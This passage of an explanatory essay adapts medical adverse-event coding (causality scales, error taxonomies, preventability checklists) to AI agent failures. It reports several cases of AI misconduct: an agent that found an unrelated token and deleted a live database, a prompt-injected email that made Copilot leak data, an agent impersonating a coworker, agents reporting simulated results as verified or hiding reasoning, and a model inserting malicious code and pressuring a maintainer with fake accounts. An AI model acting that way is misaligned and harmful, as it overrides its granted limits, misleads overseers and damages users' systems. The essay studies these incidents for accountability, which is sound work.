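| Did it return when she took the drug again? | +2 | −1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Could something else have caused it on its own? | −1 | +2 | +2 |
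| Did it return when she took a placebo? | −1 | +1 | 0 (not tried) |
| Was there a toxic level of the drug in her blood? | +1 | 0 | 0 (not measured) |
| Did it get worse with a higher dose or better with a lower one? | +1 | 0 | 0 (not known) |
| Had she reacted this way to a similar drug before? | +1 | 0 | 0 (no) |
| Did objective evidence confirm it? | +1 | 0 | +1 |

Her total is 7, which is graded "probable". That grade covers scores of 5 to 8, while 9 or more is "definite", 1 to 4 is "possible" and 0 or less is "doubtful". One answer can change the grade. If she had also been badly dehydrated, that could have explained the low blood pressure, so the +2 would become −1 and the total would drop to 4, or "possible".

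Naranjo and colleagues tested the scale with two physicians and four pharmacists, who graded 63 suspected reactions. Kappa between pairs of raters was 0.21 to 0.40 when they used their own judgement and 0.69 to 0.86 when they used the scale. Breaking one broad judgement into small questions greatly improved agreement. But an unanswered question scores 0, so a poorly documented reaction can get the same grade as a well-documented one with mixed evidence.

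The other common method comes from the World Health Organization and the Uppsala Monitoring Centre (WHO-UMC), which runs WHO's database of suspected reactions. Instead of adding up points, the assessor compares the case with written criteria, such as timing and other possible explanations, and chooses "certain", "probable", "possible" or "unlikely". Two further categories are "conditional", for cases that more data may settle, and "unassessable", for cases where the information is too thin or contradictory and nobody can add to it.

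Both methods link the harm to the *drug*, not to the *error*. Some patients feel dizzy on the correct dose of amlodipine, so a "probable" grade doesn't establish whether the extra 45 mg caused the dizziness. A coder needs a separate question to assess whether the error caused the harm.

For many agent failures, the link between the agent's action and the harm is obvious because a log shows the command and the loss seconds apart. It is less clear in other cases, such as when a shop's sales drop on the day its agent changes the prices, since a competitor's discount might be the reason. Naranjo's questions about timing, alternative explanations and what happened afterwards would work well here. Repeating the exposure is also much easier than in medicine, where doctors can rarely justify giving a patient a suspect drug again. Engineers can rerun a copy of an agent on a copy of the data, and they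 should do so several times because the same model may act differently on each run.

### Slips, lapses, mistakes and violations

Medical cause codes owe a lot to the British psychologist James Reason, whose *Human Error* (1990) sorted unsafe acts partly by what the person intended:

- **Slip:** the plan was right but the action went wrong. The doctor means 5 mg and writes 50 mg.
- **Lapse:** someone forgets a step. A nurse forgets the evening dose.
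- **Mistake:** the action went as planned but the plan was wrong. The doctor believes that 50 mg is a normal dose.
- **Violation:** someone knowingly departs from a rule, often for an ordinary reason. A nurse skips the barcode check because the scanner is slow.

Mistakes and slips need different remedies. A lecture on doses might prevent a mistake but not a slip, since a doctor who slips already knows the right dose. A warning on the ordering screen might catch both.

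Reason also described safety as a series of defences, each with gaps, often pictured as slices of Swiss cheese. An overdose reaches the patient when it gets past the ordering software, the pharmacist and the nurse. Some gaps are active failures by people close to the event. Others are latent conditions, such as understaffing or a confusing screen, that may have existed for years.

The Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS), developed for aviation, turns this idea into codes. Ezell and colleagues list its four levels. The examples here are invented.

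| HFACS level | Medication example | Possible agent counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Organisational influences | The hospital cuts its pharmacists' hours | A company launches an agent before finishing its tests |
| Unsafe supervision | A new doctor covers a busy ward alone | A manager lets the agent work on live systems overnight with nobody watching |
| Preconditions for unsafe acts | Staff keep interrupting the doctor | Nobody has told the agent that the database is live |
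| Unsafe acts | The doctor writes 50 mg | The agent deletes the database |

The top two levels are the easiest to miss, because a ward report or an agent's log mostly covers the bottom two. To code the top two, someone has to interview managers or read records of their decisions.

### Where a root cause ends

Hospitals and companies often look for a single "root cause", but the usual objection is that this is only where the investigator stopped asking. For example, a doctor might write the wrong dose because a colleague interrupted, and the colleague might have interrupted because the budget left the ward short of staff. Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, argued in 1990 that investigators tend to work backwards until they reach a familiar cause they know how to fix. By that reasoning, a training department will often conclude that poor training was the cause.

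The objection is right about the word "root", but coders don't need to find an event's ultimate origin. They need to stop tracing causes at the same point each time, for a stated purpose, and a written rule can achieve that. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, use such a rule for failed runs by groups of agents. They look for a "decisive error", a step that, if done correctly, would have turned failure into success, and they take the earliest if there are several.

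Researchers can also test what they think caused an agent's failure by rerunning part of the task, which a hospital can't do with a medication error. For *TrajAudit* (2026), a study of coding agents, annotators replaced the step they held responsible with a corrected one and let the agent continue from there. If the agent then succeeds, the original step probably contributed to the failure, though it may not have been the only cause.

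However, this rule only identifies causes inside the run. Correcting the agent's decision to delete a database doesn't explain why its token allowed deletions, so a form still needs to record contributing factors. Some people would code the missing safeguard instead, which is closer to judging preventability.

### How well coders agree on causes

*Towards standardized measurement of adverse events in spine surgery* (Mirza, Deyo and colleagues, 2006) tested a long list of causes with 18 categories: 15 types of error from an earlier Harvard study and three kinds of "no error". After three hours of group training, four experienced doctors (an orthopaedic surgeon, two neurosurgeons and an anaesthesiologist) independently coded 141 adverse occurrences in 53 patients. They could select several factors but had to name the most important one.

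Overall kappa was 0.35. Agreement was substantial (0.61 or higher) for only four categories: technical error, failure in communication, systems failure and no error. So the doctors could often tell whether there had been an error and recognise a few broad kinds, but they couldn't reliably use most of the list. Mirza and colleagues suggest that agreement was low because the short written accounts lacked detail and because problems often came in cascades, which made it hard to isolate the cause of each one.

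A long list also gives coders more similar options to choose between, which probably explains some of the disagreement. Mirza and colleagues did not test a shorter list on the same events, so their study can't show how much. For computer-use agents, which operate a screen as a person would, the annotators for *CUADebug* (2026) agreed on the broad category of error 94.6% of the time and on the exact step 85.8% of the time.

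But agreement doesn't always fall as the list grows. Li and colleagues had a second person code 150 failures from GitHub and 80 from research papers without seeing the original labels.

| Field | Categories | Kappa, GitHub | Kappa, papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who or what was responsible | 3 | 0.71 | 0.79 |
| Stage of the work | 5 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Capability involved | 6 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| Type of failure | 65 | 0.65 | 0.72 |

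On the research papers, the coders agreed more about the 65 types than about the five stages, perhaps because it is easier to recognise "unsafe code execution" in a description than to decide when planning ended and execution began. In an early trial of the scheme, agreement was only about 0.3 to 0.4, similar to the spine surgeons'. Li and colleagues then rewrote the codebook and its boundary rules. For example, choosing a bad tool while planning belongs to the planning stage, but giving the right tool a malformed value belongs to execution.

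### Cause schemes for agents

Ezell and colleagues sort causes into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors, and list the evidence that would help identify each.

| Group | What it covers | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| System factors | Training data and feedback, learning methods, the developer's standing instructions, scaffolding | The standing instructions, scaffolding logs, system documents and records of changes |
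| Contextual factors | How the user defined the task, the tools, the information available | The user's prompts, web pages and other outside material, the tools' versions, permissions and errors |
| Cognitive errors | Failures to notice, understand, decide or act properly | The model's reasoning, responses and actions, with timestamps |

The evidence in the bottom row can also help identify the other two groups. Ezell and colleagues illustrate cognitive errors with a coding agent adding payments to a website. It might overlook existing code, fail to understand that subscriptions need repeat billing, choose a less secure way to collect card details, or leave out error handling. They treat these as descriptions of behaviour, without assuming that the agent thinks as a person does.

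The public seldom sees this evidence. In the Microsoft 365 Copilot case, where a malicious email could make the agent leak data, Ezell and colleagues could name a likely factor in each group, but they could not tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the hidden commands as hostile or recognised them and complied anyway. Even the company may lose the evidence. They report that in 2025 Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and kept nothing under its agreements with some customers. A coder who opens a case two months later may have to enter "unknown" for most causes.

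The three groups also have no separate place for management decisions, such as when to launch, which HFACS puts at the top.

MAST classifies failures in systems where several agents work together. Its 14 failure modes cover poor specification and system design, agents working at cross purposes, and failures to check the work or stop at the right time. Paul and Nandy (2026) report in *Compound AI System Reliability* that MAST's annotators reached a kappa of 0.88.

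MAST is better at recording what went wrong than why. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, had a Claude model read 95 failed runs, assign MAST modes and trace each failure to its origin. (A different team defined the 12 failure modes described earlier.) "Incorrect verification" applied to 44 runs. Of these, 16 began with a wrong decision, 16 with an agent making something up, and 12 with garbled handoffs between agents, misread information or a defective brief. Adding another checker in response to all 44 might fix few of them, because the checker would need to look at different things in each case. There is no figure for how well the model's coding agrees with human coding, so the exact split is uncertain.

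In *Characterizing Faults in Agentic AI*, Shah, Morovati and colleagues (2026) coded type, symptom and root cause separately for 385 faults from 40 open-source projects, arriving at 34 types, 12 symptoms and 12 root causes. The most common root cause was a mismatch between the data one component produced and the format another expected (28.0%), followed by changes in outside software that the agent relied on (21.9%).

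| Symptom | Most closely associated root cause | Share of cases with that symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to install required software | Outside software changed | 93% |
| Failure to build the program | Outside software changed | 56% |
| Odd behaviour by the agent | Components handled the agent's stored state inconsistently | 50% |
| Failed exchange with the language model | The model provider's interface changed | 45% |
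| Crash from an unhandled error | Errors were not passed on properly | 42% |

The strongest link between a symptom and a cause is nearly a restatement, since software that won't install has often become incompatible with something. Odd behaviour is the symptom most like an agent failure, and guessing its most common cause is right half the time. A coder who infers the cause from the symptom will therefore often be wrong. The percentages also may not apply to deployed agents, because many of the 385 faults are ordinary software problems that developers reported before an agent did anything for a user.

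Paul and Nandy studied 150 incidents that had affected users or led to an emergency call to an engineer. They grouped 23 failure modes into five categories by the part of the system where the failure began: retrieving information (38 incidents), generating text (31), using tools (29), coordinating the work (28) and passing data between components (24). In one case, a scheduled job changed how a search index represented documents. The search tool kept returning documents, but many were irrelevant, and the model wrote fluent wrong answers for nine days before a user complained. Coding by origin puts this incident under retrieval, although users saw only bad text.

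Their own categories don't fully follow that rule. One generation mode is "hallucination under noisy context", and Paul and Nandy say that generation failures often start with poor retrieval, so some of the 31 might belong with the 38. They report a kappa of 0.84, but only after the coders reconciled their differences in two rounds. This shows the coders could come to share an interpretation, and it is not comparable with the spine surgeons' 0.35.

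### Finding the step that went wrong

It is often hard to say which step in an agent's log was at fault, even when the log looks complete. Wang, Wen and colleagues describe a simulated office in which an agent had to ask a coworker, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent, logged into the office chat as an administrator, renamed its own account "Alex Turner". It then sent the question to someone else and spent 81 turns waiting for a reply. A coder could record the cause as the unauthorised renaming, the message to the wrong person, or the failure to check during the long wait.

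Zhang and colleagues collected 184 failed runs and had experts mark the responsible agent and the decisive step. The experts were unsure about 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated method in 2025 found the right step 14.2% of the time.

Models have improved since then. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer ones on the same collection. GPT-5.6 Terra scored best on short runs, which averaged nine steps, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored best on long runs, which averaged 29.

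| | Short runs | Long runs |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing at random, roughly | 11% | 3% |
| *FALAT*, a specialised tracing method | 46% | 29% |
| Best model in Zheng and colleagues' test | 52% | 39% |

The scores in *FALAT* (2026) come from a separate study, so they are not exactly comparable. Zheng and colleagues' percentages are also consistent with a test of only 28 long runs, in which a single run changes the score by almost four points. Naming the responsible agent was easier than naming the step. Claude Opus 5 got the agent right in 82% of long runs but the step in only 36%. Companies have since released stronger models, so these scores are probably out of date.

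Zheng and colleagues also found that small open models often encode the right answer internally but don't output it. One Qwen model identified the right step in 11% to 14% of short runs, depending on the prompt. A simple classifier they trained on the model's internal activity identified it in 48%. Better prompts alone may therefore not show how well a model could identify the right step.

People do better than models, although the comparison is rough because the tasks differ. Two annotators for TrajAudit agreed on the earliest decisive step with a kappa of 0.78. Using several models doesn't remove the need for people. The model judges used for *MAESTRO* (2026) disagreed about detailed causes, even with the same inputs and definitions.

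Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the experts' labels. Wang, Wen and colleagues compared their own model-generated account of where each failure began with the experts' decisive step in 88 runs. The two matched in 40 runs. In another 37, the account placed the start at an earlier step, usually because a plan or list of facts already contained the wrong assumption that a later step acted on. Asking where a failure began is slightly different from asking which step was decisive, so a codebook has to specify which question coders should answer.

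Models are more dependable on the broader question of whether a failed test is the fault of the coding agent or of the test itself, for example because the instructions were ambiguous. Human annotators for *Verifying the Verifiers* reached a kappa above 0.84 on 158 such cases, and the best automated system reached 0.833. Weaker models tended to attribute the agent's errors to the test. For now, it seems sensible to let a good model decide between agent and test, and have a person confirm the exact step in serious cases.

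### What medicine's cause codes lack

Attackers write text to trick AI agents into harmful actions, whereas nurses rarely encounter a chart altered to trick them into giving an overdose. If coders record the attacker in a separate field, as the Agent Incident Registry does, they can still use the cause codes to identify the weak filter or excessive permission that let the attack work.

Several companies may also contribute to one failure. One may supply the model, another the scaffolding and others the tools, while a customer decides what the agent may do. Wang, Wen and colleagues found an example in the runs that Zhang and colleagues had collected. In 26 of the 58 long runs, the model provider's content filter blocked a request from the lead agent and stopped that agent. In 25 of those 26, the experiment's software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. The experts who labeled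 the runs blamed an agent other than the lead in 21 of those 25. Their labels may still identify real earlier errors, but counting them would not reveal that the filter had stopped the lead agent.

MAST assumes a shared workspace and a common coordinator, but agents that work for different people or companies may each keep private records. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) lists failures with no MAST equivalent, such as an agent never finding out what another agent could do. A coder who has only one company's log might call this poor planning. It would help to record who controlled each contributing factor and whose logs the coder had seen.

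A nurse interviewed about an error may misremember what she was thinking. An agent's written reasoning is available immediately, but it may not show how the model actually reached its decision. Ezell and colleagues warn of this and cite evidence that penalising models for bad reasoning in training can teach them to hide it. The written reasoning is still useful, since OpenAI's models have written about cheating on a test before doing it. A coder should compare it with the agent's actions before using it to assign a cause.

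Reason's distinction between a slip and a violation depends on what someone meant to do, and nobody has a dependable way to establish that for an agent. Coders can more easily record what information the agent had and what it did with it. Wang, Wen and colleagues studied 95 runs. In 68 of them, something in the log contradicted the error before the run failed, but the agents acted on it in only seven. In 41 runs the evidence was in an agent's input but no agent mentioned it, which looks somewhat like a slip. In 19 an agent acknowledged the evidence and carried on. One, for example, noted that some distances were "simulated" but still reported them as verified. That is closer to a violation, but a coder can record it without deciding what the agent intended.

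### Several codes, one code or "unknown"

The main reason to allow several causes is that many events have more than one. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 34 of 95 runs, a second, independent fault contributed to the failure. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) marks a set of contributing steps. If an agent keeps sending the same failed query, it marks every repeat after the first.

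But assigning multiple codes to an event makes totals harder to interpret. Someone who investigates for a week will assign more codes than someone who spends ten minutes, so a careful company may appear to have more problems. The category totals also add up to more than the number of events, as they do with the registry's OWASP codes.

A single primary code solves the adding-up problem and helps a manager send the case to one team. But when coders have to pick the "most important" cause, they may disagree as often as the spine surgeons did. The choice also affects who is blamed, which gives a company with several suppliers a reason to pick one of them. Li and colleagues use a better rule, which is to code the stage where the evidence shows the defect began or, if the evidence doesn't show this, the first visible sign of trouble. Two coders can check that against a log without having to agree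 on which cause mattered most.

Their code for mixed responsibility works less well. It covers failures to which the agent and outside conditions both contributed, as well as failures where the evidence doesn't favour either cause. Combining the two hides how often the coders couldn't tell which cause was responsible. They used the code for only ten of 1,196 GitHub failures, partly because they had already divided the reports into single faults.

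Coding schemes should include an "unknown" code for cause, even though busy coders may overuse it. Without one, coders have to guess or leave the case out when the cause is unclear, and a reader can't tell a guess from a finding. Paul and Nandy accepted only incidents with a documented root cause, so their percentages exclude the failures that engineers never understood. Shah and colleagues' root-cause counts add up to 361, not 385, and none of their codes explains the other 24.

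The best arrangement is probably a short list of contributing factors, each marked "yes", "no" or "unknown", with one primary code for the earliest fault that the evidence supports. An "unknown" should show whether the missing evidence can still be obtained, as the WHO-UMC categories do. Having coders name the missing log can discourage overuse of "unknown". Analysts can also calculate a separate kappa for each factor and use only the reliable ones. For example, the spine surgeons' list was unreliable as a whole, but their codes could still have been used to count communication failures.

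## How should preventability be judged?

NCC MERP defines every medication error as preventable, so reviewers instead judge whether somebody could have avoided the harm. They usually do this after deciding that the medicine caused the harm. In *Inappropriate prescribing defined by STOPP and START criteria*, for example, the expert panel rated avoidability only when the link to the drug was at least "possible" on the WHO-UMC scale.

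An agent failure is not necessarily preventable, because an agent can exceed its authority in a way nobody yet knows how to stop. A coder can therefore ask whether the failure was preventable and, separately, whether the harm was. At PocketOS, a confirmation step might have prevented the deletion, while a copy of the data stored elsewhere would probably only have shortened the outage.

### Checklists and definitions of good practice

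Schumock and Thornton published a widely used preventability checklist in 1992. It has seven questions, and in *Drug-Related Deaths in a Tertiary Hospital*, a reaction counts as preventable if any answer is "yes". Other researchers have added questions and sorted them into two sections. *Causality and preventability assessment of adverse drug reactions and adverse drug events* describes a version in which any "yes" in section A classifies the event as "definitely preventable". If there is none, the reviewer moves to section B, where a "yes" classifies it as "probably preventable". If every answer in both sections is "no", the event is classified as not preventable.

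Suppose a woman takes warfarin to prevent blood clots, and her doctor tests her blood monthly to check the dose. She catches a stomach bug and hardly eats for a week. The warfarin's effect becomes too strong, and she goes to hospital with a nosebleed that won't stop. Her blood test result there is far outside the safe range.

| Section | Question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| A | Had she reacted badly to this drug before? | No |
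| A | Was the drug wrong for her condition? | No |
| A | Was the dose, route or frequency wrong for her? | No |
| A | Did a test show a toxic level or an abnormal result? | **Yes** |
| A | Did she go without a known treatment for the reaction? | No |
| B | Did staff leave out a necessary test? | Not reached |
| B | Did another drug interact with this one? | Not reached |
| B | Did she take the drug incorrectly? | Not reached |
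| B | Did staff leave out a preventive measure? | Not reached |

The bleed is classed as "definitely preventable", although the doctor chose the right dose and tested the patient on schedule. The abnormal result proves that her treatment had gone wrong by the time she reached hospital, but not that anyone could have prevented this.

In 1990, the Danish researchers Hallas, Harvald and Gram took a different approach, in which reviewers compare the patient's care with good medical practice and choose one of four categories.

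| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Definitely avoidable | The treatment went against present-day knowledge of good practice |
| Possibly avoidable | Nobody made a mistake, but effort beyond what the case required could have avoided the harm |
| Not avoidable | No reasonable measure would have avoided it |
| Unassessable | The information is missing or contradictory |

The warfarin patient could fit any of the first three Hallas categories. One reviewer might call the bleed "possibly avoidable" because an extra blood test during her illness would have gone beyond what the doctor was obliged to do. Another might think that doctors should tell every warfarin patient to call when they stop eating, and choose "definitely avoidable". If the doctor did tell her and she forgot, a third might choose "not avoidable". The checklist gives a consistent answer, but for a poor reason. The Hallas scale is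 based on the right question, but reviewers must decide for themselves what good practice requires.

### Does the choice of method matter?

Earlier studies had judged between 28% and 80% of adverse drug events to be preventable, according to *Methods for evaluating adverse drug event preventability in emergency department patients* (Woo, Cragg and colleagues, 2018). To see how much the method mattered, Woo and colleagues reviewed 1,356 events in patients at Canadian emergency departments. A pharmacist and a physician independently rated each event using three methods, then discussed any disagreements until they agreed.

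The best-practice method used a definition derived from Hallas's. Under the error-based method, adapted from Health Canada, an event was preventable if it involved a medication error or a risk factor that someone could have changed. The third method was an expanded Schumock-Thornton checklist with 18 questions.

| | Best practice | Error-based | Checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Definitely or probably preventable | 64.1% | 64.3% | 68.6% |
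| Definitely preventable | 6.4% | 6.9% | 45.2% |
| Kappa between clinicians, preventable or not | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| Kappa between clinicians, definitely or probably | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.40 |

The clinicians disagreed about equally often with each method. If each of them called about 64% of events preventable, a kappa of 0.53 means that they gave different answers for roughly 290 of the 1,356. Once they had agreed on an answer, switching methods seldom changed it (kappa between the methods' final ratings was 0.88 to 0.99). This suggests that they disagreed about the cases themselves, and that a different method would not have helped much. Researchers who watched them work saw that some disagreements arose because pharmacists and physicians had different ideas of best practice, or because a patient's earlier blood tests were at another hospital where the reviewers couldn't see them.

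The agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are interchangeable, because the same people rated each event with all three. Someone who has just called an event preventable will probably call it preventable again on the next form. The methods also differed widely in how certain the ratings were. The checklist put seven times as many events in the "definitely" group as the best-practice method did, largely because of questions like the one about the warfarin patient's blood test. Woo and colleagues recommend merging "definitely" and "probably", which makes sense when clinicians can barely tell them apart.

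Other studies have tested more directly whether a new form helps. In *Development of the Liverpool Adverse Drug Reaction Avoidability Assessment Tool* (Bracken, Nunn and colleagues, 2017), three reviewers first tried the Hallas scale on 50 cases. Agreement between pairs of reviewers was low (kappa 0.21 to 0.36), and it was lower still when they used a modified version on another 50 cases (0.06 to 0.16). The team found "an effort exceeding the obligatory demands" especially hard to judge. They replaced the scale with a flow chart in which reviewers look for a published guideline or treatment plan and check whether staff followed it.

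Six reviewers then used the flow chart on 50 more cases and reached an overall kappa of 0.31, no better than with the old scale. Discussion didn't help either, as groups of three matched an expert panel's answer only 47% of the time, compared with 54% for individuals.

But the same flow chart did much better in Qatar. In *An investigation into the avoidability of adverse drug reactions*, Danjuma, Al Shokri and colleagues (2020) had four doctors rate 44 cases with the flow chart and the modified Hallas scale. The median kappa was 0.67 for the flow chart and 0.36 for the Hallas scale. In *Avoidability of drug-induced liver injury (DILI) in an elderly hospital cohort*, the flow chart scored higher on one measure of agreement (0.61 to 0.53) but lower on another (0.50 to 0.63).

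So a different form can help, though not reliably. The flow chart's advantage is that reviewers can look up a guideline, whereas "good practice" depends partly on their own judgment. This only helps if a clear guideline exists and reviewers read it. Bracken's reviewers agreed most often about cancer drugs, which tend to have detailed protocols, although there were only nine such cases. Some reviewers relied on memory and misquoted guidelines. A codebook for agents would need to name the standard and give coders its text.

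### Preventable deaths

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine estimated that medical errors killed 44,000 to 98,000 Americans in hospital each year. *How many deaths are due to medical error?* found that the two studies behind the estimate had not defined a preventable event or formally tested whether reviewers could judge preventability consistently.

For Rodney Hayward and Timothy Hofer's *Estimating hospital deaths due to medical errors* (2001), doctors reviewed the records of 111 patients who had died at seven US veterans' hospitals. The doctors judged that optimal care could have prevented 22.7% of the deaths, but rated only 6% "probably or definitely preventable", according to KFF Health News' *JAMA Report Says IOM Medical Errors Study Overestimated Number of Deadly Mistakes*.

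They rarely agreed on which deaths those were. When one reviewer rated a death probably or definitely preventable, the next was slightly more likely to call it definitely *not* preventable (18%) than to agree (16%). With so much disagreement, the total depends on how many people review each death and how the researchers combine their answers. In an extreme hypothetical case, reviewers might each call 6% of deaths preventable but choose them at random:

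| Rule for counting a death as preventable | Share of deaths |
|---|---|
| The only reviewer says so | 6% |
| At least one of three reviewers says so | 17% |
| At least two of three reviewers say so | 1% |

Real reviewers do better than chance, so the gap would be smaller, but adding reviewers would still raise or lower the total, depending on the rule for combining their judgments. A finding that "17% of failures were preventable" is hard to interpret unless the report states that rule.

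The patients' prognosis mattered even more. Many were so ill that better care might have gained them only days. After adjusting for variation between reviewers, Hayward and Hofer estimated that about 0.5% of those who died would have lived at least three more months in good cognitive health with better care. A report on the same deaths could therefore give the preventable share as 23%, 6% or 0.5%.

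A reply in the newsletter of APSF (2001), an American anaesthesia safety foundation, questioned the reviewers' neutrality. By then the Institute's figures were famous and many doctors resented them, so reviewers may have wanted, perhaps unconsciously, to find fewer errors. The reply also pointed out that 6% was close to the 8% in an earlier Harvard study. That similarity gives some support to the overall share, but two studies can reach similar totals even if their reviewers can't agree on individual deaths. Hayward himself told *patient safety alert* that the study generally supported the idea that "there is a big problem".

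For agents, the equivalent of prognosis is whether the harm would have happened anyway. If an agent wrongly cancels an order for goods the supplier has already run out of, a confirmation step would have prevented the cancellation, but the customer still wouldn't have received the goods.

### Hindsight and outcome bias

Reviewers nearly always know the outcome of the case they are judging. Hindsight bias is the tendency to see an event as more predictable once one knows it happened, which the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff called the "knew-it-all-along" effect, according to *When common cognitive biases impact debriefing conversations*. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by how it turned out. If a patient bleeds after taking a prescribed drug, a reviewer with hindsight bias thinks the doctor should have seen the bleed coming, while one with outcome bias thinks worse of the prescription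 because the patient bled.

Researchers can easily demonstrate outcome bias by changing only how a case ends. In *Does Knowledge of Clinical Case Outcome Influence Supervisor Evaluation*, 62 supervisors of trainee family doctors in the Netherlands scored diagnostic decisions in written cases in which only the final sentence varied. The decisions averaged 6.26 out of 10 when the patient did well and 5.25 when the patient did badly.

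Preventability ratings may be less sensitive to the severity of the outcome than judgments of responsibility are. In *Investigators are human too*, an experiment on incident investigations, participants held staff more responsible when the harm was worse, but rated avoidability at about 4 out of 5 whatever the outcome. The high ratings might reflect hindsight bias, since every participant knew that something had gone wrong, or the incidents might have been avoidable. The experiment can't separate these two explanations.

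A checklist's rules can introduce hindsight bias. Woo and colleagues point out that a usually harmless drug interaction counts as "probably preventable" only when it harms a patient. Thousands of other patients may have taken the same combination safely, even though their doctors' decisions were no better.

An agent's log can be shown to a coder without its ending. For example, a coder could read the PocketOS log up to the command before the deletion, along with the agent's permissions, and list the safeguards the task called for. Another person could then compare that list with what happened. The coder would still know that the log came from an incident, so it would help to mix in some logs from runs that ended well.

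### Preventable by whom, with what, known when?

When Woo's reviewers agreed that an event was preventable, they still argued about who could have prevented it. Some named the patient, who hadn't taken the medicine properly, while others named the prescriber or a health system that hadn't passed on records. When an AI agent fails, the parties who could have prevented the failure may be separate companies.

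Press reports in the AI Incident Database give more detail on the PocketOS incident. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. When its credentials failed in a test environment, it searched the company's code, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete a storage volume at Railway, which hosted the data. OECD's machine-written record attributes the harm to the agent's "autonomous decision", while PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, blamed "systemic failures". Neither description identifies a safeguard that a coder could record, but the details in the press reports suggest several.

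| Who | Possible safeguard | What a coder would need to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer (Anthropic) | Train the model to stop and ask when its credentials fail | Had earlier tests shown it searching for other credentials? |
| Company that offers the agent (Cursor) | Require approval before destructive commands | Did such a check exist, and was it switched on? |
| Tool provider (Railway) | Require confirmation before deleting a volume | Had other customers lost data this way? |
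| User (PocketOS) | Keep the token out of files that the agent can read | Did PocketOS know that the token allowed deletions? |

A single code for "who could have prevented it" would have the same drawbacks as a single code for cause. It seems better to give each party its own "yes", "no" or "unknown" and name the safeguard beside every "yes". The codebook also has to define the roles. PocketOS was a user of Cursor, but a company that builds an agent for its own customers would belong in the second row. OpenAI was in the first two rows when Operator bought the eggs.

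A judgment that a failure was preventable must also take into account when the failure happened. ThreatCluster's *AI Agent Deletes PocketOS Database in Seconds Due to Misconfigured API Token* reports that Railway has since changed its interface to prevent similar deletions. This shows that Railway could have added the safeguard, but not that it had reason to do so before April 2026. Hallas's categories work well here with a small change. A coder could record whether the safeguard was standard practice when the failure happened, available but uncommon, or unknown until afterwards. An attack that nobody had described before would usually belong in the last group, but might belong in the first if it happened again six months later.

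### The CASE framework's rule

*The CASE Framework* (Telukunta, Lilis and Baron, 2026) uses a coding rule that comes close to a judgement of preventability. It divides the control of agents into four layers: the individual agent, groups of interacting agents, the people who supervise agents, and the operation of many agents at scale. The primary code is the earliest layer that would have interrupted the failure if it had worked correctly. Other contributing layers become secondary codes.

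The rule makes a coder consider what would have stopped the failure, instead of only recording that the agent made a mistake. But it assigned 52 of 62 incidents to the first layer, the individual agent, and Telukunta and colleagues acknowledge that it pushes codes there "by construction". A well-designed agent could have avoided most failures, including many in which a supervisor also failed to step in, and the rule assigns these to the agent because that layer comes first.

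Checking the layers in reverse order could greatly change the results. Large-scale operation, the fourth and last layer, was a primary or secondary code in 49 of the 62 incidents. If correct functioning at that layer would also have interrupted those failures, a rule that started with the last layer would assign all 49 to operations. A reader would then conclude from the same incidents that companies need better deployment and monitoring instead of better agents.

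Telukunta and colleagues use secondary codes to show that most failures involve several layers: 51 of the 62 incidents had at least one secondary code. These codes are the least reliable part of the data. Two models from different companies reached a kappa of 0.643 across 363 candidate incidents, and most of their disagreements were about whether to include a candidate in the study. On the incidents they included, their secondary codes overlapped by an average of only 0.173, where 1 means identical sets. The first author resolved the disagreements, so the published pattern depends heavily on one person's judgement.

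The layers also don't correspond to companies. An agent's tool permissions belong to the first layer, but in the PocketOS case Railway issued the token, PocketOS stored it, and Cursor ran the agent that used it. A manager couldn't tell from the label "layer 1" which company to contact.

### Replaying the event with one safeguard added

Engineers can rerun an agent's task to test preventability as well as cause, which doctors can't do with the warfarin patient. They restore a copy of the system as it was just before the failure and let the agent continue. They do this many times, with and without an added safeguard, and compare how often the agent fails.

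Suppose a coding agent deletes a live database. Engineers replay the task 50 times from a point shortly before the deletion. They then replay it another 50 times, changing only the agent's instructions, which now say that the database is live and that the agent must ask before deleting anything.

| | Deleted the database | Did not | Failure rate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the notice | 20 | 30 | 40% | 28% to 54% |
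| With the notice | 2 | 48 | 4% | 1% to 13% |

The notice cut the failure rate by 36 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 20 to 50. If the notice had no effect, chance would produce a gap this large less than once in 10,000 times. A smaller test would have been much less convincing. If two of five runs had failed without the notice and none of five with it, chance alone would put both failures in the group without the notice two times in nine.

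Even without the notice, the agent left the database alone in 60% of replays, so the original failure was partly bad luck. To judge whether the notice would have prevented *that* failure, the engineers should consider only the runs that fail without it, which are 20 in every 50. At most two of those would still have failed with the notice, so it would have prevented at least 18, or 90%. This is a much better basis for coding the failure as "preventable" than two reviewers' opinions, though the 90% is an estimate from a small sample.

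The engineers should also check that the agent can still do its job, because a notice that made it avoid every file would also result in zero failures in 50 runs. They can repeat the test with each company's safeguard in turn. They may well find that several would have worked, in which case several parties could have prevented the event.

Some safeguards can be judged without a replay. If the agent's token can't delete anything, the deletion can't happen by that route, however the agent behaves. Replays are most useful for safeguards that depend on behaviour, such as instructions, training or a warning that a person has to read.

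A replay is only as reliable as its copy of the original conditions. Web pages change, tools get new versions, and the developer may have withdrawn the model. If engineers simulate the missing parts, the agent may respond to differences from the original that they hadn't noticed.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran into these problems when it replayed one of its own incidents. In July 2026, during a test of hacking skills, Claude Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. AISI's *Incident Report* says that AISI had given the models access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of 43 runs.

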